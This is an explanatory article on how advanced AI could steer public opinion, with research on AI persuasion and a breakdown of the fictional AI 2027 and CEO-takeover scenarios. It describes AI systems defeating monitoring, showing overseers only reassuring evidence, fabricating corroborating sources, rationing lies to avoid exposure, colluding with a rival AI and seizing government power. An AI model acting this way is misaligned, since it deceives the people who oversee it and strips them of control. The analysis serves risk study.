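# How advanced AI systems could steer public opinion after the arrival of AGI

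## What it means for an AI to steer public opinion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Some of that work is persuasion, which advertisers, lawyers and politicians do professionally. A system that could persuade as well as they do, and that talked every day with a large share of the population, could affect what whole countries believe and how they vote. The people who own or direct the system might use it to shift opinion in their favor. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might also influence people to advance its own goals.

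### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by honest or dishonest means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The wider sense fits the evidence better, because researchers who survey people before and after a conversation can tell whether their views changed, but often not what changed them.

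Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments to bring people to beliefs they authentically endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation doesn't require an outright lie, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts emotional framing as manipulation when it sways a judgement regardless of the argument's merits.

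Suppose a shopper is choosing a washing machine. One salesman says that the more expensive model uses half the water, and hands over the test figures. Another falsely claims that a customer is coming back at four for the last one in stock. Both may sell the same machine, and it may be the right one for the shopper. But the shopper can check the water figures, whereas the lie works only as long as the shopper doesn't find out.

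A third salesman gives only true figures but leaves out the repair record, because he earns a commission on that model. People disagree about whether this is manipulation, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not yet reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation when an AI agent does the influencing. Either way, the salesman is steering, which means choosing what to say or withhold because of the beliefs or actions it will probably produce. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives a hypothetical political example. A man watches a debate between two candidates and then messages his AI companion, which asks what he thought and leads the conversation towards doubts about one of them.

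AI can also persuade people when nobody is trying to steer them. For this reason, *Artificial Influence* leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion. It cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended to convince him.

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a particular person into granting access or taking an action, as when a caller claims to be from the IT department and asks for a password. It need not affect public opinion, but it is a related concern. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) warns that manipulating even a few key individuals could enable catastrophic outcomes.

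### From Bostrom's "superpowers" to Barnes's doubts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential early version of the concern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that would far exceed human performance in virtually every domain. He listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, social manipulation would help such an AI escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it favoured. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) describes the skills involved as social and psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric.

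Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that only beat every human debater would not qualify. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Bostrom's book, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which also disputes Bostrom's argument, proposes treating the risks as a set of well-understood narrow tasks. That seems sensible for persuasion, because researchers can measure how well a system persuades without first settling whether superintelligence is possible.

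In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider the legal and ethical implications of a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal unless they had similarly powerful AI on their side. Many things that would be wrong to impose on people are acceptable if they consent, but consent would no longer protect people against such a system. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or if an "AI guardian" approved the transaction. The related term "superpersuasion" has a lower threshold, requiring only persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans.

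In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes asked whether AI systems might become dangerously persuasive before they could plan strategically over long periods. Her essay, which predates ChatGPT and draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, gives several reasons to think they might. Demand for persuasion already exists, since advertisers spent about $400 billion on digital ads in 2020. Training data would also be cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations, and the developer can ask people what they believe after each one. And a developer who trains on customer ratings may unintentionally produce a system that tells people what they want to hear.

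Barnes's most important point is that an AI assistant could build influence over time. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and although no campaign can supply every voter with a friend, an AI assistant could come close to being one. If it is right for months about matters its users can check, they may start to rely on it for matters they cannot check, and let it summarise the news for them. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave 15% to a stronger system that about half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might lie to them. She called these "very made-up numbers" and judged the whole threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than that of standard alignment failures.

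Barnes also gave two reasons for doubt. One is that the effects of social media, the usual precedent, are probably overstated. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017, and the propaganda studies she looked at found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. If brief exposure to the right message could convert people, we would expect to see more conversions. This is a strong reason to doubt the power of advertisements and posts, but a weaker one for assistants, because most of those studies looked at minutes of television a week, while people might spend hours with an assistant.

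The other doubt comes from evolution. People who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly in the ancestral environment, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's important decisions. Deliberate attempts to find such ways, including the American MKUltra programme, had little success, though Barnes's impression is that MKUltra was not careful research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) replies that humans evolved defences against other humans, and that a superintelligence might find strategies as foreign to them as the moves AI systems used to beat the best Go players. The analogy is imperfect because a Go program gets an exact result after every game, whereas what a person says just after a conversation is, as Barnes notes, a poor guide to what they will believe and do later. The paper's better reply is that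 an AI could build trust first and manipulate afterwards. The evolutionary argument covers untrusted strangers, and an assistant that someone has used for two years is no longer a stranger to them.

### Four premises

The general argument that AGI could steer public opinion has four premises: the system is persuasive, it reaches many people, it or its operator has a reason to steer them, and nobody notices or stops it in time. The argument fails if any premise is false. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. But they are probably not independent. People who trust a system use it more, check it less and are easier for it to persuade, so the premises tend to be true together, which should raise the estimate somewhat above 6%.

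Persuasiveness may have a ceiling, because some beliefs rest on family, income or group loyalty, and no choice of words may change them. Unlike a leaflet, an AGI would know each listener and earn trust through useful work. The evidence that knowing the listener helps is weaker than it looks. *Artificial Influence* argues that persuasion works best when it is personal, but supports this with figures on what customers say about personalised shopping, and Simon reports that tailoring added little in newer research on political persuasion. Trust may matter more. People take a doctor's advice seriously because of the doctor's record, and an AGI that correctly did its users' accounts and diagnosed their illnesses would build a record too. AI's ability to persuade is less in doubt now than when Barnes wrote, given the finding that AI systems out-persuade human experts.

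Software differs from people most in its reach. A campaign has to recruit and train every canvasser, while an AI company can run millions of copies of one model at once, at any hour and in any language. The copies would also share any bias the model has, whereas the biases of a million human advisers would differ and partly cancel out. *Artificial Influence* adds that opinion now spreads from person to person, but that a system talking directly with millions of people could bypass this process and shift mass opinion quickly.

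Simon objects that the real bottleneck is attention, since most people will not choose to talk to a political chatbot. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The language model is cheaper, but not dramatically so. The objection holds for a campaign that has to buy its audience, but it is much weaker for an assistant that people already open every morning for other reasons, because its maker pays nothing extra to mention politics.

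Humans have obvious reasons to steer public opinion. Governments and parties want support, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* adds advertisers, platform operators and model developers, who can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. Whether an AI would have reasons of its own is more contested. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) argues that influence over people is useful for almost any goal, because people can keep a system running and give it resources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that until capable robots are common, a rogue AI would need humans to supply its electricity and hardware. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against this line of thought, saying that natural selection gave humans their drive for dominance and that a machine need not share it. Even if he is right, the argument in *AI Deception*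 does not require such a drive. It requires only that the system has a goal human help would advance and can see the connection. An AGI could see it, and could also follow a plan for months.

An AI that steers public opinion might still be caught. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a short online essay, describes a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back when strange things happen. The essay replies that some historical figures took over nations anyway, and that an AI could pick human proxies and help them do the same. These examples show that persuasion can win power, but not that it can do so unnoticed, because most of those figures rose in public view.

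AGI might make it easier to steer public opinion in secret. Rivals and journalists can see a television advertisement and answer it, but a private conversation with an AI has only one human witness, and if every user hears something slightly different, no single transcript looks alarming. The operator usually holds the records, which helps if the operator is honest. AGI's speed would also leave less time to respond, and the people who ought to respond would be talking to the same system. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI adviser gains control of a government partly in this way. Barnes imagined a cruder method, in which companies facing regulation have their companion bots tell users that the bots are afraid of being shut down.

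The International AI Safety Report found that there is currently limited evidence of malicious actors using AI to manipulate people, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. That could mean that few are trying, or that successful attempts are hard to detect.

### How to read the size of an effect

Researchers mostly report the results of persuasion experiments in one of two units. One is percentage points, which measure the average shift on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with a control group. Suppose 1,000 people rate how far they agree that a city should charge cars to enter its centre. Half of them first discuss the charge with a chatbot that argues for it, and the other half, the control group, discuss cooking. If the control group then averages 50 and the others average 58, the effect is 8 percentage points. Researchers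 need the control group because answers drift for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

An effect of 8 points may mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in five moved by 40 while the rest stayed put. It does not mean that 8% of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 46 to 54 crosses the middle of the scale but someone who goes from 10 to 18 is still firmly opposed. Simon compares a shift of 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and, after talking to the barman, leaving lukewarm about it and still preferring white wine. Percentage points can also measure other things, such as vote share in the propaganda studies Barnes mentions, where one or two points would decide a close election.

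A standardised effect is the shift divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread. If answers about the charge have an SD of 25 points, the 8-point shift is 8/25, or 0.32 SD. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to a position more favourable than about 63% of it. Standardised effects let researchers compare studies that used different scales, but they depend on how much people already disagreed. If the SD were 10, the same 8-point shift would be 0.8 SD.

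Neither unit measures how long a shift lasts or whether people act on it. To learn that, researchers have to survey the same people again weeks later or measure something they do, such as giving money.

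## An AI adviser that gains control of a government: the AI 2027 scenario

Persuasion experiments usually measure the effect of one or two conversations, whereas a political adviser may talk to the same few people every day for years. Nobody has tested what happens when a highly capable AI holds that job, so the most detailed account of how it could go wrong is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how an AI company builds a superhuman AI that takes control of the United States government and then of the world. The scenario is not evidence that an AI would behave this way or that the plan would work, but it sets out a complete chain of steps that readers can check for weak ones.

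Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with co-authors including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped and restarted it many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They admit that much of it is guesswork, especially after 2026, and compare predicting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. According to a note added to the website in November 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

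### How Agent-5 gains influence

The company in the story, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to develop better AI systems. By autumn 2027 some of its researchers suspect that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4, but their opponents argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, which leads to the "race ending", the darker of the scenario's two endings.

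Agent-4 is misaligned, and it designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which share a memory and can read the company's emails and internal messages. Agent-5 uses these to work out what evidence would make the committee stop it and what would make the committee trust it more. It then makes sure that only reassuring evidence turns up. It also defeats the company's monitoring.

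The committee is easy to persuade because it decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. Agent-5 presents polished prototypes of what it could do with more freedom, such as running power plants more efficiently, inventing profitable products and helping with military research. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy.

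In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets its new powers while public opinion is still against it, because a few people make the decision. After the leak there was a large backlash, and one American in five named AI as the country's most important problem. When China offers major concessions in return for a pause in AI development, most Americans favour negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he sides with them.

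In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and does the work of an outstanding employee at a hundred times the speed. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing both a laptop and a best friend. Some officials refuse to use it and fall behind rivals who do. Within a few months Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials and has information about everything important happening in the government.

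Agent-5 now begins to steer the government by slanting its advice and brokering favours. For example, it tells one politician that a certain senator wants something and might support the politician's agenda in return. A good chief of staff also brokers favours, but only for one side. Agent-5 advises almost everyone involved, so it can encourage the deals that help its own plans and let the others fail. It could perhaps attempt a coup at this point, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules. It does something like blackmailing an official only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it.

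A few people notice that Agent-5's advice tends to play down arguments for actions against its interests. They are right but cannot prove it, because an honest adviser might have given the same advice. Their warnings also sound like those of earlier AI critics, who warned of engineered diseases, floods of disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which happened. Agent-5 stays gracious and hardly needs to attack its critics, because other people call them Luddites and conspiracy theorists.

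In AI 2027, the wider public gets Agent-5 in 2028. Many people lose their jobs, but they are happy to be replaced because the economy is growing very fast and politicians who take Agent-5's advice are generous to the unemployed. New medicines arrive every week. These benefits are real, and people can see the money in their own bank accounts, so they work better as propaganda than slogans would. Even suspicious people often become less wary of Agent-5 after long conversations with it.

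Agent-5 then reaches a secret agreement with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. Each AI warns its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying new weapons, and each military responds by giving its AI more control. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them with a jointly designed successor. Most people take the peace as a sign that AI is safe. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, having decided that humans are in the way of its factories.

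### Why the story needs so little persuasion

In an appendix on superpersuasion, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they think a superintelligence might be able to talk an ordinary person into betraying their country through a computer terminal. They aren't sure, so nothing in the story depends on it, and they deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. Agent-5 uses ordinary office politics and lobbying instead. According to the appendix, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

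The appendix does mention one reason to take stranger kinds of persuasion seriously, the AI Box experiment. One person plays an AI locked in a computer, and another, who has said that no AI could talk its way out, plays its guard. The guard can win simply by refusing to release the AI, yet some guards have lost. This is weak evidence about real guards, because a player who gives in releases only an imaginary AI.

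The comparison with a lobbyist fits the committee, which already wanted to continue, but it fits the later steps less well. An oil company's lobbyist has to compete with lobbyists for other causes, and a senator who meets him knows who pays him. Agent-5 has neither problem, because the senator thinks it works for her. Even if it argued no better than the lobbyist, it would have far more influence. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reports that AI systems have already out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations, but Agent-5's position matters more to the story than its skill at arguing.

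Agent-5 gains this position by being useful, which earns it the kind of trust that Barnes expected people to place in a reliable assistant. Once officials learn about the world largely through its summaries, it can leave out the facts that would make them doubt it. It never needs an irresistible argument. The closest it comes to one is the claim about Chinese weapons, which generals believe partly because they already feared it was true.

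### A politician with a trusted AI

*AI 2027* covers the capture of a whole government in a few pages. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, examines in more detail how a single politician might come to believe a lie. Its author has run tabletop exercises designed by the *AI 2027* team, in which players must decide how persuasive the AIs are. The author thinks most players underestimate this because they imagine a salesman, whereas an official would have good reasons of their own to believe the AI.

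In the essay's example, an AI tries to make a busy politician distrust a longtime adviser. It tells the politician that the adviser is secretly undermining them. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. A think tank publishes a report, fabricated by the AI, that uses convincing graphs to argue that the adviser has often been wrong about foreign policy. The politician also gets angry constituent emails about the issue the adviser said to ignore. The AI wrote some of these emails and amplified the rest. When the politician asks for the other side of the case, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's warnings about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

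The trick works because agreement between sources is normally good evidence. Suppose the politician starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, then hears the charge from six sources, each twice as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. If the sources are independent, the odds double six times, from 1:99 to 64:99, and the politician should now put the chance at about 39%. But if one AI is behind all six, they count as a single source, so the odds double only once and the chance is about 2%. A politician who doesn't know that the reports share a source will overestimate the chance even if they reason correctly from what they know.

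The essay argues that an AI could get most people to believe something slightly crazy, such as that an old colleague is disloyal, but probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. It then answers three objections.

One objection is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen. The essay points out that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in January 2026 that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that many legislative staff already use AI to summarise bills. These examples show that officials use AI, but people often use tools they don't much trust. A comment below the essay gives a more telling example, in which British police banned the fans of an Israeli football club from a match, citing evidence that turned out to include a previous visit to the UK that an AI had invented. The police evidently believed the AI, but the mistake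 came out because other people had a reason to check.

Another objection is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. The essay replies that people have an incentive to believe a useful AI whatever it claims. An official who follows its good advice makes better decisions, wins more arguments, and gets into the habit of following it. The AI can also present whatever it wants as good for the official's constituents and chances of re-election.

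The last objection is that the truth will come out. The essay answers that people often keep false beliefs even when others try to correct them, and cites the tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The example fits poorly because those executives made money from the belief, while the politician gains nothing from losing a loyal adviser. The risk of exposure also grows with the number of lies. If an AI tells one lie to each of 50 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An AI that lies to a whole government must therefore either lie very rarely or survive being caught.

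An AI adviser's deception might well survive. The essay suggests that an official who catches a lie may dismiss it as an ordinary AI mistake. A rival AI could expose the lie, but it might be colluding with the first or lack access to the relevant files. If the two AIs argue in front of the official, he or she may just pick a favourite. The essay adds that officials who distrust their AIs will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust them. That holds only while the advice is mostly good, because officials who trusted an AI that lied often would make worse decisions and fall behind. The AI would therefore have to save its lies for the decisions that matter most, which would give it fewer chances to steer the government but also make the lies harder to find.

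### Persuasion or deference?

A reader objects in the comments that the essay is not really about persuasion. The reader argues that human technical advisers are often mildly misaligned, since they exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that democracies have coped with them. The reader then asks what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that a human adviser could not.

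The author replies that a human adviser influences only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judge for themselves whether the adviser is right. An AI would advise many of them at once, and would also summarise the documents and conversations that they might otherwise use to check its claims. The reader accepts that officials would be tempted to leave every strategic question to an AI as capable as Agent-5, but would call this deference to competence. The reader also finds it odd to describe an AI as extremely persuasive when the argument barely depends on its skill at persuading.

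Deference to Agent-5 counts as persuasion in the broad sense, but it doesn't depend on eloquence, just as a trusted doctor may be a terrible debater. Testing Agent-5 in ten-minute arguments with strangers would therefore reveal little about its influence over a minister who has relied on it for a year. Making it less eloquent wouldn't reduce that influence much. Deferring to a competent adviser is usually sensible, but it is dangerous here because Agent-5 has goals of its own and nobody can tell.

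### How far can political talent go?

Some sceptics doubt that extraordinary political talent exists, in machines or in people. Magnus Carlsen has beaten the world's best chess players in many tournaments over many years, whereas famous politicians have typically risen to power only once or twice, in one country and period, so it is hard to separate their skill from luck. If political genius were like chess genius, some people should have repeated their success in very different political systems, but there are no clear examples. Politics may have a low ceiling on skill, because chance affects the results and opponents adapt.

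A related argument is that people are rarely persuaded when they do not want to be. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want the hypnotist to succeed. Salespeople train in persuasion, but beyond a fairly low level of skill, their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and trying many times.

The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. A politician who wins power usually tries to keep it and has no reason to move abroad and start again, so few people take the sceptics' test. Lyndon Johnson, as Robert Caro's biography portrays him, plausibly had extraordinary talent, though he showed it within a single political system. Even so, we should be unsure how much better than Johnson anyone could be, and very doubtful of any scenario that required Agent-5 to be a thousand times better.

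*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that luck matters but argues that an AI could work around it. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. It could also back many ambitious people at once, as an investor backs many start-ups, and put more effort into those who make progress. The essay adds that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, which suggests they were not merely lucky. But many other people have written plans for taking power and failed, and their plans are little read. The argument about backing many people is stronger because this method works even if nobody can predict who will succeed, although each extra recruit is another person who might reveal the plan.

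The point about salespeople may even favour the AI. If success depends on finding the right audience and trying often, a system with millions of copies can do both at little expense, even if there is a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be. As for people who don't want to be persuaded, the officials in *AI 2027* want Agent-5's help. They don't resist its advice because they don't see it as an attempt to persuade them.

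### When a person directs the AI

An AI that backs ambitious humans is using them for its own ends. In October 2025, Alex Kastner reversed the roles in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's chief executive fears the government will take the company from him, so he has an AI secretly train the company's future models to be loyal to him while they appear to follow the official rules. When the government sets up its Oversight Committee, the members believe they share control of Agent-4. A few consider grabbing more power, and Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

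Public opinion matters more in this version. Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post. It helps other ambitious people too, but does a better job for him and his allies, and occasionally sabotages his rivals at important moments. By now it runs the recommendation algorithms of most social media sites, or at least writes the code for them. It shows people slightly more good stories about him and slightly fewer bad ones. An ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. The chief executive then gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself.

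Agent-5 lets the public discover gradually that the chief executive is in charge, so he never needs to seize power openly. The President bungles a crisis, and the chief executive steps in and resolves it. Congress passes a disastrous law, then backs down when he urges it to. People joke about his dominance at first and later take it for granted.

In *AI 2027*, developers fail to give the AI the goals they intended, whereas in Kastner's scenario they have learned how to set an AI's goals and one of them abuses the method. Making AI systems do what their developers want would therefore prevent the disaster in *AI 2027* but make the one in Kastner's scenario possible. Kastner's scenario also requires a company with a commanding lead, a chief executive who would take power if he could, and a world in which nobody can reliably check an AI's goals.

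AI Futures Project admits that the last condition is hard to reconcile with the first. If nobody can check the AI's goals, the chief executive can't either. He couldn't tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one until the disloyal one turned on him, so he would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. The team's members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over for itself, but these are guesses. Kastner also thinks that a suitably worried government could prevent this kind of takeover more easily than it could prevent misalignment, starting with rules that force AI companies to be open about what they are doing.

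The most detailed criticism is a reader's comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The reader doubts that slightly biased feeds and a little sabotage could multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than ten. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 1% chance to only about 9%, but a 10% chance to about 53%. The reader thinks the chief executive's starting chance is low, and compares him to TikTok, which a few years ago could also have adjusted what millions of people saw. The reader doubts that TikTok could have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power, because it is hard to shift the balance of power that far without the losers noticing.

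Another commenter answers that Agent-5 would not need superhuman political skill because it is a collective of millions, and a million robots that were merely expert fighters could probably defeat the US army. The analogy is shaky because hearing the same message from a second chatbot may add very little, whereas a second robot adds firepower. Kastner argues more convincingly that Agent-5 would know what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them, and that the chief executive is already rich and prominent when the story begins. The sceptical reader eventually agrees that the plan would probably work if the AI were wildly superhuman at politics, as *AI 2027* rates Agent-5, but still doubts that it would work with a weaker AI.

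Researchers have studied how to nudge large groups of people, but a third commenter sees no evidence that an AI could go from there to making a particular person do a particular thing. Social media feeds do not give an AI that power. The job of adviser could, because officials and candidates ask an adviser what to do next. TikTok, for comparison, chose which videos people saw without writing the speeches or planning the campaigns of the politicians who might have objected.

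## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does not need to argue better than a human lobbyist to gain control of the government. Real AI systems may already argue better than one, at least in typed conversations. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites two reviews of older research. The first, from December 2023, covered 121 randomised trials and found that AI changed people's views and behaviour about as well as humans did. The second, a later review of eight studies, found no significant overall difference. But these reviews compared AI with people in general, so they provide little evidence of how it would do against experts, and early AI systems could not match professional debaters.

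*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against experts. The team, most of whom work at Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. They published the results in June 2026 and later added a survey of the same people, taken months after their conversations.

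### How the contest worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. Software matched them at random with an AI or a human who argued for the position. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards the participants rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

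The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the comparison measures the effect of the arguments rather than the effect of chatting with a machine. The persuaders included six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told the models to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked best among the strategies that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared in 2025.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 ordinary Prolific workers, who earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. To find more talented amateurs for the second group, the researchers held a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 competitors, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI. They could win up to £1,000 and also earned about £8 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI.

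The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They could win the same prizes as the tournament winners. They had three weeks' notice, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and voted on which positions everyone would argue for.

The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The software blocked copying and pasting for everyone, so that no human could paste in AI-written text.

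### The AI's lead

The table gives each human group's average effect compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over that group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated both from the first three experiments combined.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
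| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The last two columns add up to the AI's own effect, about 13 points. Someone who would have rated a position 45 after the control chat would rate it about 53 after talking to a debater and 58 after talking to the AI. The AI's lead over the debaters is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, since its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points.

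The AI led on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups examined. Its lead was larger among people who started out opposed. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, compared with 3.7 at the 75th. This may be partly because someone who already rates a position at 80 out of 100 can move up by only 20 points.

Some individuals could have been more persuasive than the AI even if the average person was not, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's persuasiveness. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment and 25 in the second, so the researchers adjusted extreme scores towards the group's average to allow for luck. None of the 318 adjusted estimates (some debaters took part twice) exceeded the AI's. The most persuasive debater had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments.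 Without the adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but luck alone would have produced about 16 such estimates if every human had been as persuasive as the AI.

These results partly support sceptics who think political talent has a low ceiling. World-class debaters, who had practised for nearly nine years on average, did only about one point better than people who had won an online tournament. But the AI beat the debaters by more than four points, so the best humans tested had not reached the limit of what a typed conversation can do. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, whom they did not test, might do better than the people they recruited.

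### Why the AI was more persuasive

The researchers next tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then tried again to persuade people on the same issues, for the same prizes.

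Coaching made their messages 19% longer and increased the number of checkable claims by 54%. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have helped. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages as short as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

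The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to bring the AI's overall average down to a target. If E is the target average, p is the share of the sample collected so far and M is the average length so far, the next request is (E − pM)/(1 − p) words. For example, if the target is 51 words and the first half of the sample averaged 60, the researchers would ask for (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words. This method controls only the average, so single messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

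The limited AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation compared with about 37 for the unlimited AI. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned were both about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and how well their partner understood them fell about half as far, and the limited AI seemed more human to them.

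Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI was more persuasive than the humans because it delivered more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After they adjusted for the number of claims, humans and AI were about equally persuasive. In most of the human conversations, the persuader said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

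The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The limited AI made about 12 and did no better. The debaters therefore persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or answered what the other person had just said. The experiment also changed speed, length and content together, so it shows that the limits removed the AI's lead but not that making fewer claims was the reason.

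If making more claims does persuade people, it may be because each claim adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. In a conversation about charging cars to enter a city, for example, a parent might ignore nine facts about traffic and respond to the one about asthma. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

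An AI can already write 294 words in under a second, faster than anyone can read, so writing faster would not make future systems more persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect by 4.2 points. Even if tripling the number again added as much, few people would read 111 claims in one sitting. To become more persuasive, a future system would have to find better arguments. The tie between the limited AI and the coached debaters suggests that the models in these experiments argued no better, per word, than the best humans.

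### Whether people noticed false claims

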